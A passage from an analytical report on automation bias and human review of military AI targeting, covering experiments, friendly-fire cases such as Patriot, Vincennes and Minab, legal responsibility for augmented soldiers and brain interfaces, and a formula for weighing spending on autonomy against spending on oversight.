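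People's attention also drifts when they supervise a machine. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had missed his motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, cites his account and the later finding by American safety regulators that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged enough. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that it was unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in". Yet Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that designers who don't know how to solve a problem hand control back to the human, who may have no chance of success.

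Pressure to agree is harder to measure. An operator who refuses a target usually has to explain why, while one who approves it can cite the software's recommendation. In an example from the CSET study, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

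### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to look.

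In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and they did 23% of the time. They changed it more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was described as well tested.

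Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their background in AI. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere between. The results followed that curve:

| Background in AI | Chance of switching, lowest score | At the peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
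| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

If officers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more before further training makes them rely on it less. But the experiment compared different people rather than tracking the same people as they learned, and few participants were at the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

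Participants who moved from a wrong answer to a right one also counted as switchers, so switching didn't always mean making a mistake. Participants who were guessing had good reason to take advice, and most could barely do the task. During practice, with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, when guessing would give 2.5.

### Cadets and doctors

The same test has since produced better evidence about soldiers. At West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 cadets took it in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

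In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials, or about one in twelve, and the public did so in an estimated 18.2%.

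The cadets were also far better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly against 52%. The gap in errors remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the gap but say they can't prove it. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it becomes dangerous if a manufacturer exaggerates the testing.

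The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The AI gave correct advice in only about half the trials, so participants would have had to reject nearly all of it. Many of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Participants in both aircraft experiments also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the machine's, a protection that many real systems lack. An operator who sees a box labelled "tank" from the start never forms a separate opinion. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission.

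Language models add a further problem because they can give fluent reasons for wrong answers. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. One group received sound diagnostic advice from a language model and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored about 73%. Many doctors followed the errors, even though they had more training than most soldiers who use such tools will get.

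### Patriot and Aegis

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to their headquarters. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

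A human in the loop did not prevent these mistakes. According to the CSET study, in some of the war's friendly-fire incidents Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm each engagement, and the person confirmed the wrong target. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Reacting fast made sense against ballistic missiles, but crews carried the habit over to aircraft. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher quoted in the study concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

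Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system can track and identify aircraft and missiles, and can fire without a human command while a person watches. But the Navy uses it differently, with several qualified sailors working to identify each aircraft, which they can do by hand even when the automatic functions are on. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft may be faulty, and tells them to send planes to look if they can.

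Kahn and colleagues use the comparison to show that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. The two services belong to the same armed forces and used similar machines, but the Army's crews learned to defer to them while the Navy's learned to question them. The comparison can't establish which approach is safer, because the services face different threats and serious accidents are too rare to yield a reliable rate for either. Even under the Navy manual, crews must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if it doesn't identify itself and time is short. In December 2024 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. Both crew members ejected safely.

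A person who reviews the threats a machine displays cannot catch the ones it misses. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery that had been running for about 100 hours lost track of an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A more sceptical operator would have made no difference. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) points out that specialists already knew about the software fault and had written a correction, but had not hurried to install it because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding blames the distance between the soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software.

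### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew reported it as a military aircraft descending towards them.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Once the crew expected an enemy fighter, they read ambiguous information as confirmation.

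Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this algorithm aversion, meaning that the crew rejected the machine's correct output. The CSET study, which shares an author with theirs, says instead that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Distrust of a good system calls for experience of it working, whereas a crew that can't find the system's answer needs a better display. Later analyses support the second reading. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from successive altitude readings during a battle. Ding also traces the disaster partly to how the Navy developed and bought the software.

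People can misjudge a target when the machine is right, and a fully automatic Aegis might not have shot down the airliner. But it would still have needed rules about which aircraft to attack, and the people who wrote those rules could have made mistakes too.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The officers said the main check was confirming that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

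Checking only that the target is male would catch few errors. If Lavender had tracked a militant's phone and his wife now carried it, a reviewer might notice a woman's voice. If his brother now carried it, the reviewer would find a man and approve the strike.

The Israeli army denied the account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

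Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long reviewers spent on targets and how many they rejected, which the army has not published. But if the commanders knowingly accepted a high error rate, the reviewers were following orders rather than showing automation bias, and teaching them to be more sceptical of software would have changed little.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began investigating in March. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. Public knowledge of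 the role of software therefore comes from journalists and anonymous officials.

Their accounts agree that the original error was human. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images showed a separating wall by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

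Accounts differ on whether software made things worse. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the analysts who had built the target list. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

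Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that by September, officials involved in the investigation listed too much reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab school strike, along with old intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and an order that led American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The officials said some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

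Both accounts could be true. People put the wrong entry in the database, and other people may have failed to look for it because they thought the software would. That would be an error of omission, the kind the aircraft experiments could not measure. No public evidence so far shows that an AI chose the school by itself. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, the Anthropic model used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

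Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. NDTV reported that targeting experts have suggested a similar check against public maps. Either check could catch an error like the one at Minab. But staff could come to rely on the new function as they reportedly relied on Maven, so it would be safer to add it to human review than to use it to justify less human review.

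### Does requiring human review make matters worse?

In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, in areas such as policing and welfare. He found little evidence that people can do what those policies ask. He also argued that the requirement makes a poor algorithm look acceptable, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say.

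An army might turn down a targeting program because it is wrong one time in ten. The manufacturer adds a screen on which an operator approves each target, and the army buys the program. If operators approve nearly everything, the system is still wrong almost one time in ten, but it now complies with a policy on human judgment.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers often put a human in the loop without deciding what the human is there to do. A person who is there to correct errors needs time and information that a person who is there to take the blame does not. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that the features that make AI useful to an overworked officer, such as reducing mental effort, also encourage the officer to hand over too much judgement.

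Defenders of human review reply that designers can improve it and testers can measure it. The CSET study calls automation bias a "tractable issue". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon certify systems before it awards contracts, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once troops have the equipment. For example, an operator who needs a second camera angle may have no way to get one at that point.

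Airports already test baggage screeners with software that inserts fake images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Armed forces could do the same in exercises by adding known errors to a list of targets, then counting how many errors the operators stopped and how many valid targets they refused. The results might be embarrassing. In 2015, American undercover inspectors reportedly got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. But officials could act on that finding, and the public has no comparable finding for any military targeting system.

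Green's proposal is close to this reply, since he would make agencies show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. He and the defenders of review would disagree mainly about systems whose reviewers failed that test. Green would have the agency give up the algorithm if it could not justify using it, while a ministry at war might decide that a weak check was better than none.

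### What makes review work

Training helps most when it includes the machine's failures. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues trained volunteers to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though they could still miss its errors. The US Navy responded to the Vincennes disaster with a research programme on decisions under stress. In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise rising stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Those teams did better in simulated air defence than teams without the training. The CSET study also recommends requalifying users when a system changes, since an update can leave an experienced operator with outdated instincts.

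**Time** helps if new information can arrive while the operator waits. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado thought that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. At Minab, a longer wait would not have helped unless someone had also compared the target with a recent photograph.

An interface can make people think before they agree with a machine. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave some participants an AI's answer with an explanation, while others had to decide for themselves before seeing the answer, wait for it, or ask for it. The second group followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but liked the software less. A ministry that chooses equipment by asking soldiers which version they prefer might therefore reject the safer one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review that likewise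 found the most effective designs push users to verify an answer independently.

**Authority to refuse** has the weakest experimental support. Airlines have taught junior crew to challenge their captains since the early 1980s, and reviews of this training found that crews behaved better in simulators but could not establish that it prevented accidents. The military evidence comes mostly from failures. Kahn and colleagues warn that even well-calibrated officers could make bad decisions if their procedures required them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified. An army could test the effect of this authority by running the same error-seeded target list twice, once under a commander who accepts refusals and once under one who demands more strikes.

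## Who answers for mistakes by augmented soldiers and human-machine teams

Courts and commanders have ruled on stimulants, vaccines and soldiers' right to sue. They have said much less about mistakes in which software made part of the decision, and nothing about weapons controlled by brain signals, so most of the material on those subjects is scholarly argument.

A drug or implant changes the person who would normally answer for an attack, and that person may then blame the drug or implant, or whoever supplied it. Human-machine teaming raises a different problem, because a machine that nobody can punish makes part of the decision.

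### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it. If a machine keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory, its maker and its user may both be unable to predict and control its behavior, so it seems unfair to blame either.

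Robert Sparrow, who later proposed the minotaur model of teams, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does.
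3. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon chose the target itself.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do has still decided to release it. Similarly, someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it attacks a child. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders share responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions because they decide where and under what limits it operates.

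A commander who uses an autonomous weapon recklessly is easier to hold responsible than one who uses it carefully. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The law of command responsibility concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and software does not commit crimes. If a well-tested autonomous weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no one to convict. This can also happen with human pilots, but few people think it makes piloted aircraft unlawful.

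States are easier to hold responsible. Under a rule that dates from the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it did not admit legal liability and the Navy disciplined nobody on the ship. Compensation alone will not satisfy people who think responsibility requires a guilty person.

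### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to make sense of contradictory readings.

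In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

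Vasquez had been looking away from the road, and police said she was streaming a television programme. Elish's idea is hard to test because, as in this case, the nearest person has often made a real mistake, and the dispute is over whether the blame is in proportion to the control they had. Her evidence also consists of selected cases, and nobody has counted how often operators take too much of the blame. Still, investigators who find no programmer or commander clearly at fault have a clear incentive to blame an operator who pressed "approve", as some Patriot operators did in Iraq.

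### The Tarnak Farm bombing

The best-documented case involving augmentation is a bombing in Afghanistan on the night of 17 April 2002. Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying two F-16s back from a patrol when they saw flashes near Kandahar. The flashes came from Canadian soldiers practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp. Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to stand by and later to hold fire. He declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

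During the flight, both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine, a stimulant that aircrew call a "go pill". Air Force doctors had prescribed it, along with sedatives to help them sleep afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force May Have a Bitter Pill to Swallow*. The Air Force charged each pilot with four counts of manslaughter and eight of assault, which together carried up to 64 years in prison.

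The pilots' lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired their clients' judgment. But Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, told the newspaper that he did not know whether the drug had affected what the pilots perceived, and acknowledged that it was not central to his case. His main argument was that the Air Force had never told the pilots about the exercise. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Final Report*, from the Canadian investigation, agrees that the pilots did not know about the exercise, but places the immediate fault on them. The Washington Times (2004) reported that three Air Force combat pilots who reviewed the case thought Schmidt had acted reasonably.

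The Air Force replied that fatigue was the greater danger. An American investigation had already ruled out the pills as a factor. *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003) quotes Colonel Tom Hyde as saying that the dose of 5 or 10 milligrams was small, that each pilot tested the drug before flying with it, and that taking it was voluntary. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the service had never attributed an accident to stimulants, while fatigue had contributed to nearly 100. We can't tell from those numbers which is riskier without knowing how many flights involved pills and how many involved tired pilots.

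Pilots also had less choice than the claim suggested. Under the consent form they signed, they could decline the drug, but a commander could then decide, on a doctor's advice, whether they were fit to fly the mission.

Neither pilot faced a court-martial. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and said he would support his request to retire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*. Schmidt first demanded a trial, then a year later accepted a hearing before Carlson. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports that in July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. Schmidt could no longer fly Air Force aircraft. Another general rejected his appeal that August.

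Carlson found that Schmidt had ignored the instruction to hold fire, could have flown to a safe distance, and had used self-defence as a pretext. The pills played no part in Carlson's decision. An Air Force lawyer said Gittins presented no evidence about them at the hearing, according to Fox News' *Pilot Who Bombed Canadians Has Pay Docked*. So the case set no precedent on whether a military-supplied drug reduces a pilot's responsibility.

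Gittins would have had difficulty setting one. American military courts treat involuntary intoxication much like insanity, so a defendant has to show that they couldn't understand what they were doing or that it was wrong. A pilot who was slightly more impulsive because of a pill would fall well short of that standard, although a court might reduce the sentence.

Gittins called Schmidt a scapegoat for his commanders' poor planning. Elish's term only partly fits that complaint. Schmidt had more control than most of the operators she describes, because he had a clear instruction and the means to leave. But no pilot could have made up for not being warned about the exercise.

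The Air Force kept using go pills after the Tarnak Farm bombing. The Navy, whose pilots had used them only three times in two years, tightened its controls, according to a January 2003 Military.com report, *Navy* (2003). The Air Force's latest public rules, in *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), as amended in October 2022, require signed consent. A senior commander must consult the chief flight doctor before authorising the drugs, and use is reviewed every six months to identify units that use too many or too few. The manual says the pills are not a solution to staff shortages or bad planning. The Air Force described the 2022 change as a way to standardise its guidance and did not present it as a response to Tarnak Farm.

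### Consent under orders

A soldier's consent is hard to interpret when the person asking for it also gives the orders. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that soldiers may feel coerced even if nobody intends it, because refusing can harm a career or leave colleagues with more work. Military doctors have a similar problem, since they owe loyalty to both the patient and the chain of command. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) distinguishes research from deployment. A soldier may be entitled to refuse a drug in an experiment, but refusing the same drug on a mission would probably look like disobeying an order.

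American law on the subject developed from the use of drugs meant to protect soldiers rather than enhance them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule that let the military give troops unapproved treatments without their consent when getting it was not feasible. The FDA granted waivers for pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet taken against nerve gas, and for a botulinum vaccine. A soldier sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. About 250,000 American troops took the tablets. Commanders eventually made the vaccine voluntary, at least officially.

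Many veterans later blamed the tablets for chronic illness, and in 1998 Congress transferred the power to waive consent from officials to the president alone. In the same war, Britain vaccinated troops against anthrax and plague but kept the programme secret from Iraq. As a result, many soldiers did not know what they had received, according to Chatham House.

The anthrax vaccine tested the new American law. In 1998 the Pentagon began requiring troops to take the vaccine, and it punished hundreds who refused. In December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, ruled that the FDA had never properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, so the Pentagon could not give it to troops without their consent or a presidential waiver. The FDA issued an approval within days, but Sullivan struck it down in 2004 because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The FDA approved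 the vaccine again in 2005, and the Pentagon then made it compulsory again for some troops. In 2006 the highest military court upheld the conviction of a soldier who had refused the vaccine, and in 2009 an appeals court upheld the FDA's approval.

Under these decisions, a soldier's right to refuse depends largely on what regulators have approved. That helps explain why go pills come with a consent form, since the FDA has not approved dextroamphetamine for keeping healthy pilots awake. If the FDA approved a drug for keeping healthy people alert, soldiers' right to refuse it would be much weaker. Nobody has tested in court whether a commander could then order soldiers to take it.

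### Who can sue

An augmented soldier who suffers lasting harm has little chance of suing the US government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. The rule covers even secret experiments. In 1958 the Army gave Master Sergeant James Stanley LSD without telling him. He sued after learning of it years later, and in 1987 the Court rejected his claim 5–4. Congress eventually passed a special law to compensate him.

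Since 2019 service members have been able to file claims for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Pentagon itself decides those claims. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is usually protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. A soldier with a faulty implant might therefore be unable to recover damages from either the Army or the company, though disability benefits do not require proof of fault.

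Soldiers have somewhat better prospects in Britain. In 2013 its Supreme Court let claims proceed over poorly protected vehicles and a friendly-fire death in Iraq, but warned judges not to second-guess decisions made in battle. Decisions about equipment and training made well before a battle are easier to challenge, and most decisions to augment soldiers would be of that kind.

### What the French committee would allow

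France has the most detailed official guidance on these questions. In 2020 its defence ministry published the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier*, which advises the ministry but is not law. The opinion considers only augmentations that cross "the body barrier", such as drugs, implants and some surgery. Its definition excludes headsets and ordinary exoskeletons, so it would not cover IVAS.

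The committee wants research to stay open so that France doesn't fall behind. It would permit an augmentation if the armed forces had studied its side effects, compared it with alternatives and written down who is responsible for what. The armed forces should make the augmentation reversible where they can. The chain of command would decide when to use it, on medical advice.

Augmentation generally requires the soldier's consent. French soldiers already have to accept vaccines and malaria drugs, and the committee would let commanders override consent in other cases defined beforehand. It would keep stimulants voluntary, because many soldiers manage without them. In the 2011 Libya campaign, 37% of French air force pilots did not take the slow-release caffeine they were offered, even though they flew at night. Even when a soldier has no choice, the armed forces must tell the soldier the risks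 and record that they have done so.

The committee would ban genetic modification, any augmentation that would keep a soldier from returning to civilian life, and any that would affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire. It is particularly worried about drugs that remove fear, compassion or doubt, because a soldier who feels none of them may no longer recognise an unlawful order.

The ban on affecting free will protects soldiers and also helps keep them responsible for their actions, since it is hard to blame people for choices they could not properly make. But the committee doesn't say how large an effect must be to fall under the ban, and even caffeine and lack of sleep change how people think. The opinion also gives little guidance on how to divide blame if an approved drug turns out to impair judgment, though its emphasis on commanders' duties suggests that whoever ordered soldiers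 to take the drug should share the blame.

### Interfaces that read the brain

The French committee does not rule out weapons controlled through a brain implant, although none existed when it wrote. It would treat using an implant to control an armed drone as a method of warfare, which requires a legal review. It is not yet settled whether such an interface would make responsibility clearer.

The interface could store each command with the time and the image the operator saw, so that investigators could establish whether the operator or the software acted first. But this record would not show what the operator intended. At Tarnak Farm, investigators knew from radio recordings what Schmidt had heard and said. Carlson still concluded that self-defence was a pretext, while Gittins insisted that Schmidt had made an honest mistake.

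Brain signals add another problem because software has to interpret them. Suppose an operator looks at 1,000 vehicles and decides to attack 10. The interface detects 95% of real decisions to attack, and wrongly detects one for 2% of the other vehicles. On average, it would record 9.5 real decisions and 19.8 false ones. The log would look like proof of the operator's intent, even though the operator never made about two-thirds of the decisions in it.

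In experiments published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that brain activity preceding a simple hand movement began about a third of a second before people said they had decided to move. Scientists still dispute what that means, but a brain-computer interface triggered by such an early signal could act before the operator had a chance to change their mind. The legal scholar Stephen White argued in 2008 that this could make war crimes difficult to prosecute, because criminal law normally requires a voluntary act, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that a pattern of brain activity was one.

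With shared control, the software completes or corrects the operator's command. Researchers have already done this with robot arms for paralysed people. The person steers towards an object, and computer vision helps with the grasp. This is harmless when the object is a cup, but if a drone's software inferred that the operator meant the next truck and shifted the aim to it, either the operator or the software could plausibly be said to have chosen the target.

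Information can also flow from the machine to the operator's brain. The Arms Control Association article on nuclear risk describes a scenario in which Stanislav Petrov receives the false missile warning directly in his brain, and suggests that he might have been unable to distinguish the machine's recommendation from his own judgment. No existing device can put such a recommendation into someone's mind. If one could, an operator might be sincerely mistaken when testifying about whether they or the machine had proposed an attack.

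Courts have been wary of much simpler brain evidence. In 2012, a US appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to admit a brain scan that a defendant offered as proof of honesty. A command log is a different kind of evidence, and no court appears to have ruled on one from a weapon.

Designers could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring a separate confirmation, such as a button press, before a weapon fires. That would give investigators a deliberate act to examine, but it would use up the second or so that the interface was supposed to save.

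## How to compare the next dollar for autonomy, people and oversight

To decide where to spend its next dollar, a ministry can compare how spending it on autonomy, people or oversight would change the number of wrong actions that machines propose and nobody stops. Budget totals are a poor guide because the categories overlap and a dollar buys something different in each.

### Errors that get past review

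Suppose machines propose N actions an hour, such as attacking a vehicle or sending a drone to search a wood. A share e of the proposals are wrong, and human reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through each hour is

N × e × (1 − c).

The values below are invented to show how the calculation works. Machines propose 6,000 actions an hour, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those. That makes 120 wrong proposals an hour, of which 60 get through.

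| Change | Calculation | Errors an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 | 60 |
| Halve the number of actions | 3,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Halve the share that are wrong | 6,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Catch 75% of errors instead of 50% | 6,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 | 30 |

Each change has the same effect, so the choice depends on cost. Suppose halving e takes $60 million of testing and repairs, and raising c to 75% takes $90 million of extra reviewers and better displays. Testing then costs $2 million per hourly error prevented and review costs $3 million, so testing should come first. But once the ministry has halved e, spending $90 million on review prevents only 15 errors an hour, at $6 million each. Success with one kind of spending makes the others less valuable, so the ministry has to recalculate after every purchase.

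### Which spending changes which number

Money for autonomy raises N, and may lower e if it buys better software. Testing lowers e if someone fixes the faults it finds or rejects the weapon. Human-machine teaming can raise c, for example through a display that shows a second camera angle. Augmentation can too, for example through caffeine for a reviewer at the end of a night shift. Legal limits lower N by ruling some actions out.

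A project can easily have the opposite effect from the one its category suggests. Teaming research that lets one operator run twice as many drones raises N and probably lowers c. A brain-computer interface that lets one person direct a swarm might do the same. Officials would do better to ask which number a project will change, and how they will measure the change, than which category it belongs to.

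Limits can also reduce errors by a larger share than they reduce N. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 actions are attacks on people in towns, where the software is wrong 7% of the time, and that it is wrong 1% of the time for the rest. The average is still 2%. Ruling out the attacks in towns reduces N by a sixth, but cuts the errors that get through from 60 an hour to 25. This supports banning the uses where the software is wrong most often, although the ministry needs to know the error rate for each use before it can write such rules.

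### Faster machines leave less time to check them

N and c are linked, although the formula treats them as separate. Ten reviewers who share 600 actions an hour have 60 seconds for each action, but 6 seconds if the machines speed up to 6,000 actions an hour.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when they have 60 seconds per action and 50% when they have 6. Then 2.4 errors an hour get through at the slower rate and 60 at the faster one, so ten times as many actions lead to 25 times as many missed errors. If reviewers still caught 80% at the faster rate, 24 errors an hour would get through, so the other 36 are due to the shorter review time.

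Restoring the full minute would take 100 reviewers. If each of the 90 extra seats needs five people to fill it day and night, at $150,000 a person, the added staff would cost $67.5 million a year. Better software could instead bring errors back to 2.4 an hour, but only if its error rate fell 25-fold, to 0.08%. An autonomy program that raises N therefore creates a need for oversight spending, and a budget that leaves out that spending understates the program's cost.

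Testing has a smaller side effect in the other direction. People are worse at spotting errors when errors are rare, so halving e might lower c a little and let somewhat more than 30 errors through.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for military benefit, so we can use it to compare ways to make a force safer, but not to decide how large or active the force should be. For example, setting N to zero would eliminate errors but would also mean losing the war. The formula also doesn't count sound attacks that nervous reviewers refuse.

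It also counts all errors equally. Of the 60 errors, 59 might be drones sent to the wrong field and one a missile aimed at a school. A ministry could weight each kind of error, but people would disagree about the weights, and a single average would hide that disagreement.

An enemy will try to raise e with decoys and jamming, and to lower c by attacking when reviewers are busiest. Errors may also arrive together, since every copy of a program has the same flaw. An average of 60 an hour could mean no errors for a week and then thousands in an afternoon.

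People working without machines make errors too. If unaided staff handled 600 actions an hour and got 5% wrong, they would make 30 errors an hour. The machines and their reviewers let through twice as many errors, 60 an hour, but they handle 6,000 actions, so the error rate falls to 1%. Supporters of autonomy would cite the lower rate, while critics would cite the higher total. The rate matters more if the force would have to carry out all 6,000 actions anyway, but the total matters more if speed leads commanders to attack more targets.

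The largest practical problem is that e and c are mostly unknown for real weapons. Independent testing is the main way to estimate them, so a ministry needs it before it can decide where any other dollar should go.

### The budget for independent testing

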